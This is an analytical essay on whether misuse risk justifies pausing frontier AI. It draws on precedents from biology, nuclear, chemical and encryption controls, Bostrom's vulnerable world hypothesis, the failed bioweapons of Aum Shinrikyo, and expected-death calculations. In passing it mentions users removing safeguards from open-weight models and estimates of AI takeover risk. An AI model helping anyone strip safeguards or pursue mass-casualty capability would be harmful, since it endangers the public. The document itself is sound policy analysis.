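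Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, a cell made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating one in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report on the danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had previously considered mirror organisms a long-term scientific goal. They were concerned about accidental and deliberate release. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Their recommendation would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs.

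The July 2026 policy bars American federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but as of September no government had banned the research by law, according to Huxiu. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though nearly everyone agrees it is a terrible idea. According to a RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, prevention is hard because the materials are available worldwide and many laboratories have relevant skills, and urgent because once the first organism exists, containing it may be impossible.

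This reasoning is the most similar to the case for pausing AI, because it supports stopping before anyone can prove the danger by experiment. But this pause is easy to accept because no company sells mirror bacteria and no patient is waiting for them.

### Nuclear power, chemicals and biological weapons

Nuclear power spread even though it uses some of the same materials and equipment as nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and may have reactors if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material. Inspectors measure stocks, seal containers and install cameras.

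Restricting nuclear weapons is feasible because a bomb needs kilograms of material that is hard to make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent, which takes a large plant to reach.

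Nuclear safeguards have not always worked. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 could have them within about a decade.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows the chemical industry to operate. It lists the most worrying chemicals in three groups, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses. Companies report production above set amounts, and inspectors can visit their plants. Chlorine is not listed because industry uses so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. By 2023 the member countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, although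 Syria had used chemical weapons after joining.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the convention, which governments organised, with Asilomar, which scientists organised. The convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and allows peaceful research. This barely hinders medicine, but it makes cheating hard to detect, because similar equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years while a member.

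### Encryption

From the start, the American government restricted encryption because it worried that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use strong encryption to hide their messages. It treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, and in the 1990s it generally let companies export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values (2^40), few enough for ordinary computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days using spare computing time. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, has 2^88 times as many possible values.

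US export controls on encryption failed largely because encryption software is easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, and online shopping depended on it. In January 2000 the US government let companies export most encryption products after a review.

The export controls on encryption, which were meant to hinder criminals, also made ordinary users easier to attack. Many programs kept support for the weak encryption made for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using it.

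### Why some work stopped and other work continued

The halts were narrow. Flu researchers could still track outbreaks and develop vaccines, and molecular biologists in 1974 could do most of the experiments they wanted. Little was immediately at stake outside the laboratory, and Berg and colleagues pointed out that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Halting nuclear power or industrial chemistry, by contrast, would have meant giving up electricity, fertiliser and medicines.

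The halts also involved few people, and most of them either agreed to stop or depended on public money. A government can stop a project it funds by no longer paying for it. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but they use private money, so a government would need legal powers over companies that might not want to stop.

Physical bottlenecks seem to explain how well restrictions short of a halt worked. Countries could track enriched uranium fairly well and listed chemicals less well, and they could hardly control encryption at all. But bottlenecks do not explain which technologies societies halted. Nuclear power had the tightest bottleneck and went ahead, while flu research had none as tight and stopped for a year.

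Whether societies halted work therefore depended more on what they would lose by stopping than on how dangerous the work was. They stopped even on uncertain evidence when they had little to lose, but looked for narrower restrictions when they had a lot to lose.

A general pause on frontier AI would be expensive, and broader than the one in biology in 1974. The Berg letter singled out two types of experiment, so biologists kept most of their methods. Supporters of an AI pause could point out that people would likewise keep today's models, but the pause would stop better models for medicine and teaching along with better models for hacking. A ban on training models specifically for virology or cyberattacks would be a closer equivalent. But if AISI is right that hacking ability comes increasingly from general programming skill, developers have no equally narrow experiment to stop.

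### Is AI more like encryption or enriched uranium?

AI resembles encryption because both are general-purpose. Banks and hospitals want the same models as criminals, and defenders are worse off if they get only weak versions. Published weights are also as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP was. If the comparison holds, a pause would inconvenience honest users, while attackers would find what they needed elsewhere.

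Unlike PGP, which one programmer could write, a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips to train. Only a few companies can make those chips, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. In this respect AI is more like enriched uranium, and governments could monitor large training runs much as inspectors monitor enrichment plants.

Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium because it requires scarce equipment, but the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing, like encryption software. Controls are therefore most likely to work before a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. The comparison with uranium weakens as training gets cheaper, because a bomb still needs the same amount of uranium.

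Even complete control of the chip supply would not show that a pause is necessary. Countries used their control of uranium to allow civil nuclear power under inspection, and they could likewise use control of chips to allow large training runs only after developers met security and testing requirements. Inspection would be harder for AI, though. IAEA inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a chemistry tutor or a hacking agent, so AI inspectors would have to examine the training run and test the finished model.

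### Why a lack of precedent proves little

Societies have never halted a general technology over misuse, but that record covers only four cases (nuclear power, chemistry, biology and encryption), too few to conclude that they should not halt AI. If societies halted such technologies 30 per cent of the time, and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no halt in four cases would still be 24 per cent (0.7^4).

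The record also shows only what people chose, which may not have been best. Biological weapons inspectors might have been worthwhile in 1975, even though governments did without them. The narrower restrictions were tolerable partly because their failures did limited damage. The Soviet biological weapons programme did not start a pandemic, and weak controls on encryption did not kill millions of people. If a single failure with AI could do much more damage, it would be a mistake to be as willing to accept some failures.

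Every kind of halt was new once. *Science* called the 2014 funding pause "unprecedented", according to Newser, and it went ahead anyway.

The lack of precedent is better evidence about how hard a pause would be in practice. Governments have inspected uranium, licensed exports and withheld research grants, but they have never stopped a profitable general-purpose technology in several rival countries at once. Doing so for AI would probably involve delays and badly drawn boundaries, since the much smaller pauses in virology had both.

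| Case | What stopped | How long | Main worry | What authorities or scientists could control | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | About 7 months | Accident | Their own experiments | Most work resumed under safety rules |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | Experiments making the virus spread better in mammals | 1 year | Misuse, then accident | Their own experiments | Journals published the papers, and funding rules tightened |
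| US funding pause, 2014 | Some influenza, SARS and MERS research | 3 years 2 months | Accident | Federal money | A review process that covered four projects in seven years |
| US executive order, 2025 | Suspected dangerous gain-of-function research | From May 2025, still in force in September 2026 | Mostly accident | Federal money | A lasting ban on funding seven kinds of work |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Plans to build them | No end date | Both | Research funding | A US funding ban, but no law against the research |
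| Nuclear power | Weapons in most countries, not reactors | Since 1970 | Misuse | Uranium and plutonium | Nine nuclear-armed countries |
| Chemicals | Chemical weapons, not the industry | Since 1997 | Misuse | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Countries destroyed declared stockpiles, but Syria broke the ban |
| Biology | Biological weapons, not research | Since 1975 | Misuse | Very little, without inspectors | A secret Soviet programme |
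| Encryption | Exports of strong products | Relaxed by 2000 | Misuse | Commercial exports, but not copying | Strong encryption spread, and weak versions lingered |

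## Could one invention make misuse bad enough to justify a halt?

Nuclear safeguards could fail several times without ending civilisation, because bombs are so hard to make that only governments have managed it. The case for a pause would be much stronger if some future invention let thousands of people do comparable damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what the world could do about such an invention. The best argument in principle for stopping research before the exact danger is known comes mostly from his paper, though he mentions AI only in passing.

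### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

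Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and bombs turned out to be hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could ask other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have to tell them why. A government could close every physics department, but some of the physicists would work out the reason. Nobody could confiscate all the world's metal and glass. Even in his optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities.

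The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
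- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

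Easy nukes are a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. A weapon that is fairly hard to make can still create this vulnerability if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

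His other types don't depend on anyone having unusual motives. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states have an incentive to cause mass destruction, for instance because whichever side struck first in a nuclear war would survive. In Type-2b, many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and the combined damage is catastrophic, as it would be if greenhouse gases warmed the planet by 15 degrees instead of 3. Type-0 covers accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth, so it isn't relevant to misuse.

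### Bostrom's doubts about stopping technology

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, building extremely effective policing, and establishing effective global governance. A pause on AI would be an example of the first. He has little hope of stopping all technological development, since nearly everyone in the world would have to stop inventing things. Even if governments could manage that, he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

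He prefers to slow down only the dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks. He thinks even a month's delay can help if defences are on the way.

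A pause on frontier AI would be much narrower than stopping all invention, but much broader than a halt to laser enrichment. Bostrom can recommend avoiding laser enrichment because he knows what it would make easier, but nobody knows which discoveries general AI models will lead to.

### Has anyone tried?

The second premise of the argument for a pause is that some people will try to use the power to do mass harm. Few have tried to do so with biology. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that only 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events listed in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2019 involved biological weapons. By one count, such attacks killed nine people.

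Experts have overestimated the danger before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed without an attack on the scale they feared.

Their alarm came partly from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with plenty of motive and money but not enough skill. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive known of any non-state group. His account draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues, who interviewed former leaders of the cult.

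The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin and produced perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. The cult sprayed it from trucks anyway, near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, and apparently harmed nobody. In 1993 it sprayed tonnes of anthrax slurry, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, though some birds and pets may have died.

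Aum's chemical weapons did work. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the research on Aum, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that the difference was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". An obedient model without safeguards might have supplied some of the knowledge that Aum lacked, but Active Site's laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that it could have taught that feel.

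Aum's failure is only partly reassuring. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns against generalising from such an odd case. The cult also kept trying after each failure. Neighbours complained about the smell of the anthrax slurry and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack. Prompt testing would have cost very little and might have exposed the cult in time to prevent that attack.

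People disagree about why biological attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes it mostly to a lack of technology, and says that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet give attackers much reason to choose biology. That seems right for most terrorists, but someone who wanted to kill hundreds of millions of people would still have reason to choose biology, because no ordinary bomb can do that.

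### How risk grows with the number of capable people

Suppose N people are able to attempt a mass-casualty attack, and each has an independent chance p of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| People able to try | If one in a million tries each year | If one in 100 million tries each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
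| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

At the higher rate, an attempt goes from very unlikely to more likely than not as the number of capable people grows from 1,000 to a million, even though nobody has become more malicious. If better models greatly increase that number, the long record of few attacks is weak evidence that attacks will stay rare.

The rate is a guess. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but that is a share of the population, not a yearly rate. Trained biologists may be less likely than other people to attack, since they have careers to lose and some of their employers vet them. But one spectacular attack could inspire others, so attempts may not be independent.

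Most attempts might also fail. With a million capable people, the higher rate, and a 50 per cent chance of success at each stage of the earlier four-stage attack, the chance of a successful attack would be about 6 per cent a year. If AI raised the chance at each stage to 90 per cent, the yearly chance would be 48 per cent.

Stopping most attackers may not help much against the worst inventions. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilisation, would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose a million people are willing to attack, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 1 to a million (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the risk by 5 per cent (log₁₀ 2 / 6). Safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of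 them would leave 10,000 and lower the risk by only a third. A pause that prevented the invention would remove the whole risk for as long as it lasted.

### Lone attackers, insiders and states

Whether AI creates a million capable attackers depends on which parts of an attack it makes easier. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) treats a biological attack as a chain of steps. Actors with more resources are more likely to get through each step, but there are far fewer of them. In this model, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

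Suppose ten governments and a million amateurs all attempt a task, and each government has an 80 per cent chance of completing any given step, while each amateur has a 10 per cent chance. If the task has eight steps, we would expect about 1.7 governments and 0.01 amateurs to succeed. If it has four, we would expect about 4 governments and 100 amateurs to succeed. A model that let people skip steps could therefore change who is most dangerous.

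Insiders are dangerous because they have already completed some of the hardest steps through their jobs. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. States have even more skill and equipment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War, but it found no evidence that any state programme directly tried to develop a weapon that could threaten humanity's survival.

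Sandberg and Nelson also find that if one step is much harder than the others, it is the main limit on attackers. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that this step is testing a new organism in realistic conditions. Calculation cannot replace such testing, he says, because whether the organism spreads depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets. He concludes that only a well-resourced group working deliberately could make a novel agent with global effects, and he favours having intelligence agencies look for such programmes over restricting scientists' access to biotechnology.

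Montague asserts that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones, but does not measure the difference. If he is even roughly right, better models will not soon enable lone amateurs to devastate civilisation, and governments are the bigger worry. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson take a similar view. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they complain that the AI industry's focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

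### Threats nobody has listed

DNA screening and Anthropic's classifiers are designed to detect dangers that people have already identified. A much more capable model might help someone discover an attack that involves no synthetic DNA, no recognised pathogen and no software flaw, and these checks would miss it. A pause would not require anyone to anticipate the attack, because it would hold back the model that made the discovery possible.

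The strongest reason for preferring a general pause to targeted measures is Bostrom's warning that targeted measures protect against only some "black balls" (inventions that by default destroy the civilization that invents them), and perhaps only for a time. He does not apply this warning to AI models, but it extends to them easily, because a model that speeds up research in every field helps people invent things faster, including in fields that nobody is monitoring.

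The argument is weaker if models are obedient. A developer could tell an obedient model to refuse anything it thinks could lead to mass killing, even by a method nobody has listed, and a very capable model might recognise such a method before its developer did. But a user could hide their purpose, or run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A well-meaning scientist might also make the discovery and publish it. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anybody could use a laboratory's published result to cause mass destruction.

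Some defences also work against threats nobody has listed. Respirators and clean air would help against an unfamiliar airborne germ, but not against Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of metal and glass.

The dangerous invention could also still be discovered after a pause, and it is hard to use the extra time to prepare for an attack nobody has imagined. Not knowing the threat therefore weakens the case for a pause as well as for targeted measures.

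### Unknown defences and the price of enforcement

One reply is that a model capable of discovering a new attack could also discover the defence, and that developers could let defenders use the model first. That is a reasonable hope for software, but some attacks may have no affordable defence. Bostrom suspects that nuclear explosions are an example.

Another reply is that people could cite unknown dangers against any technology. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, hacking or other means. He worries that reasoning from unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. People can just as easily imagine unknown benefits, such as a vaccine that works against every respiratory virus.

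Hanson's objection is a good one, but AI can speed up research in other fields and reduce the skill needed to use the results, so there is more reason to expect dangerous surprises from it than from better batteries. How much more is an empirical question, and the laboratory evidence so far doesn't show that AI has made mass killing easy.

The most serious objection is that the remedy could be worse than the threat. Bostrom thinks governments might need to watch everyone all the time to stop Type-1 attacks in general. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that it could help a despotic government protect itself from rebellion, and does not claim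 it would be worth having overall.

At first, a pause would be mild by comparison, because inspectors would watch data centres instead of people. But as training got cheaper, a lasting pause would require governments to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including private ones. Supporters would then have to defend either a temporary pause or a level of surveillance that would be useful to anyone who wanted to seize power.

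### Signs that such an invention is near

The urn might always contain a black ball, so we can't use a general fear of one to decide when to stop. Better evidence would be a laboratory trial in which most novices completed every core task with a model's help, or automated laboratories that did the manual work for them. If Montague is right about the hardest step, it would also be alarming for models to predict reliably, without real-world tests, how a new organism spreads.

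Developers could have trusted experts search for new kinds of attack in secure conditions and record how many get past every existing safeguard. A single discovery would be a reason to add a safeguard, but if each generation of models produced more of these attacks than defenders could deal with, that would be a reason to stop training the next generation. Governments could also track how much harm small groups do per attacker, which is the kind of data Hanson asks for. They could count failed attacks too, since Bleek thinks these can be a warning of more successful ones.

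No public evidence clearly shows any of these signs yet, but there may be little warning. Bostrom thinks the time between discovering a vulnerability and needing strict controls could be hours or days. Assessments of AI have already changed within months. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review by researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere that concluded current models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment. If governments want to wait for clearer evidence before halting training, they need legal powers and inspectors in place beforehand.

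## Do the expected lives saved by a pause exceed the lives it costs?

A pause can make a catastrophe less likely and still lead to more deaths than it prevents, because people go on dying of diseases that better models might have helped to cure. The fifth premise of the argument for a pause is that the lives saved would outnumber the lives lost. Nobody can measure either number well, but rough estimates show which assumptions matter and how far they would have to change to reverse the answer.

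### The rule

Counted in lives, a pause is worth it if:

R × D > B

R is the total reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, D is the number of people an average catastrophe would kill, and B is the number who die because the benefits of better models arrive late.

R is easy to overstate, because a pause that only postpones the risk does not reduce it. If defences do not improve during a one-year pause, a catastrophe is as likely as before, and its victims gain one year of life rather than the decades they would gain if the pause prevented it.

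If a pause delays new medical treatments, they will arrive too late for people who die waiting. Suppose better models would eventually let doctors prevent 600,000 deaths a year. A one-year delay moves the whole improvement back by a year, so by the time the benefits level off, about 600,000 more people would have died than without the delay. The number of additional deaths therefore depends on how many deaths the models would eventually help prevent each year, which could be far more than in their first year.

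### A worked example

The example uses the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, and makes these assumptions:

- Governments enforce a worldwide pause for one year.
- Defenders use the time so well that the pause removes a full year of the risk AI adds.
- All of that risk comes from models that do not exist yet.
- An average catastrophe kills 10 million people, somewhat more than the confirmed toll of COVID-19.

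The first three assumptions favour a pause, but the third is probably wrong because OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists in the survey's scenario by April 2025.

On the experts' medians, AI of that ability adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, or 120,000 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 10 million). With safeguards on the models and mandatory DNA screening, it adds only 0.1 points, or 10,000 expected deaths. (The second estimate was for a slightly different ability, which would add 95,000 expected deaths without the precautions.)

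If targeted safeguards and screening work, adding a pause saves another 10,000 lives. Comparing a pause with doing nothing gives a figure twelve times as large, but that figure applies only if those measures fail or nobody adopts them.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. The table uses this figure to estimate the lives lost to a pause, depending on what share of those deaths models better than today's would eventually prevent.

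| Share of deaths prevented | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Net result if targeted measures work | Net result if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,000 | 4,000 saved | 114,000 saved |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 50,000 lost | 60,000 saved |
| 1% | 600,000 | 590,000 lost | 480,000 lost |

Nobody knows which row is right. One per cent of deaths is about as many as malaria causes, and preventing 6 per cent of the world's roughly 10 million yearly cancer deaths would reach it. That does not seem too much to expect from a technology that could speed up research across medicine. On these assumptions, adding a pause to effective targeted measures would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents, unless better models would do almost nothing for health.

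### What would reverse the result

If targeted measures work, a pause breaks even when better models would prevent one death in 6,000; if the measures fail, the figure is one in 500. In the table's middle row, a pause breaks even when the measures have about a 45 per cent chance of failing. Someone who thinks DNA screening will arrive too late and attackers will get round the safeguards could therefore reasonably favour a pause, if they also expect only modest medical benefits from better models.

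The number of lives lost also depends on how long a pause in training would delay treatments. If clinical trials are the main bottleneck, a year without new models might delay treatments by only a month. The loss in the bottom row would then fall from 600,000 to 50,000. On balance, a pause would save 70,000 lives if targeted measures failed, but would still lose 40,000 if they worked. Developers might also catch up afterwards, because chips and training methods could keep improving during the pause.

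How well defenders use the time matters just as much. If they make only half the progress the example assumes, the larger gain falls from 120,000 lives to 60,000, and in the middle row the pause saves only as many lives as it loses.

Counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for a pause. An epidemic that killed people of all ages would take about 40 years of life from each victim, while a new cancer drug might give an older patient ten more. Better models would then have to prevent four times as many deaths to outweigh the same gain from a pause. That is about 0.07 per cent of all deaths if targeted measures work and 0.8 per cent if they fail.

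### How bad is an average catastrophe?

The survey covered epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and the average toll of 10 million is an assumption. That average depends heavily on the worst cases. For example, if the toll is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 100,000 up to some maximum (100,000 to 1 million, 1 million to 10 million, and so on), the average depends mostly on the maximum.

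| Worst possible toll | Average toll | Expected deaths a year from AI if targeted measures work | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.1 million | 2,100 | 26,000 |
| 100 million | 14 million | 14,000 | 170,000 |
| 1 billion | 109 million | 109,000 | 1.3 million |
| 8 billion | 709 million | 709,000 | 8.5 million |

If the maximum death toll is 1 billion, half of these epidemics would kill fewer than 10 million people, but the average toll is 109 million. A few enormous disasters account for most of the expected deaths, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. If the maximum is 8 billion, the expected lives saved by a pause exceed even the 600,000 lost in the worst row of the earlier table, whether or not targeted measures work.

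But assuming that a billion deaths are as likely as a million is generous to the case for a pause. If each tenfold increase in the toll made an epidemic ten times rarer, the average toll would be only about 1.4 million, even with a maximum of 1 billion. We cannot tell from past epidemics which pattern an engineered virus would follow. If Montague is right that a new organism needs testing in realistic conditions, lone attackers would mostly be unable to cause the largest tolls.

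### An estimate for open-weight models

One rough estimate from 2025 comes close to the larger figure in the example. Its author, who worries mainly about AI takeover, thought that releasing open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability.

The author put the COVID-19 death toll at about 30 million, far above the confirmed count, and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching the full estimate would take an increase nearer 0.3 points, or deadlier pandemics. The author stressed that the estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists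 there are.

The author still did not think people worried about AI takeover should campaign against such releases, but would not campaign for them either. Outside researchers can retrain open models and study how they work, which helps alignment research. The releases might also make the public more aware of AI's dangers. The author expected AI takeover and other dangers to kill about 20 per cent of humanity on average. Reducing that expected toll by a thousandth would save about 1.6 million lives, far more than would die because of the releases in a year.

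Someone who assumes that models are obedient cannot count those lives. Leaving them out, the author thought the releases would do more harm than good, valuing the yearly deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubting that open weights would add that much to the economy. But the author also thought that keeping such a model closed would mostly deal with the danger. The estimate therefore supports withholding the weights much more strongly than it supports halting development.

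### Why the case for delay changes with obedient models

Most published calculations about delaying AI are about misalignment, where the numbers are far larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent. If that meant a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying, expected deaths would be about 410 million, over 3,000 times the larger figure in the example.

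People could also learn from most misuse disasters. If an attack killed 10 million people, billions of survivors and working governments could then tighten controls or start a pause, so going ahead now does not commit the world to every later disaster. But if a misaligned system killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Bostrom's paper on timing compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

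(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The choice is usually when to launch, however, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety work lowers the risk. The best delay, in years, is:

t = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If p is 20 per cent and safety work cuts the risk by 20 per cent a year (r = 0.223), the best delay is about 3.2 years. If p is below about 10 per cent and safety work progresses at the same rate, it is best to launch at once.

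Bostrom allows p to stand for the share of the population that dies, so his formula can also give a rough answer for misuse. The 120,000 expected deaths a year are about 0.0015 per cent of humanity. Fifty years of them would add up to about 0.07 per cent, less than a hundredth of the share needed to justify any delay at that rate of progress. But this result assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish death. For someone who expects only better drugs, the table of medical benefits above is a better guide.

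When Bostrom discusses misuse, he treats it as a reason to keep pauses short. If models just below superintelligence spread the ability to make new biological weapons, waiting becomes more dangerous, and a more advanced model might help with defence. Better defence is more plausible for software than for biology.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom favors moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. With obedient models, that is close to a release hold. He says his analysis considers only the interests of people alive today and does not by itself support any particular policy. In the preface to the forum version, he adds that the best timeline overall would depend on other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances,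 but he is worried about being killed in an AI apocalypse, a much larger danger than the epidemics in the example.

### Weighing deaths against economic growth

Better models could also make people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his simple model, another year of using AI is worth the risk as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

δ is the chance that the extra year kills everyone, g is the resulting growth in consumption, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He puts v at about 6 for an average American today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra income matters less to them.

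With growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, how long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), they should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, they should not start in either case.

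Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, where the risk comes only once, at the start, a society with the faster-falling value of income should accept at most a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction for 10 per cent growth. If AI also halved the death rate, the society should accept up to 29 per cent. As in the worked example, lives are then on both sides of the trade-off.

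Jones points out that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as no worse than a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would object, but this assumption makes the simple rule easy to apply to disasters that leave survivors. Multiplying the larger yearly risk in the example, 0.0015 per cent, by 6 gives 0.009 per cent. A year of AI progress would therefore be worth the misuse risk if it permanently raised consumption by more than 0.009 per cent. If it raised consumption by 1 per cent, misuse would have to kill about 14 million people a year on average to justify stopping. These figures are only a rough guide because they apply an American value of life to the whole world.

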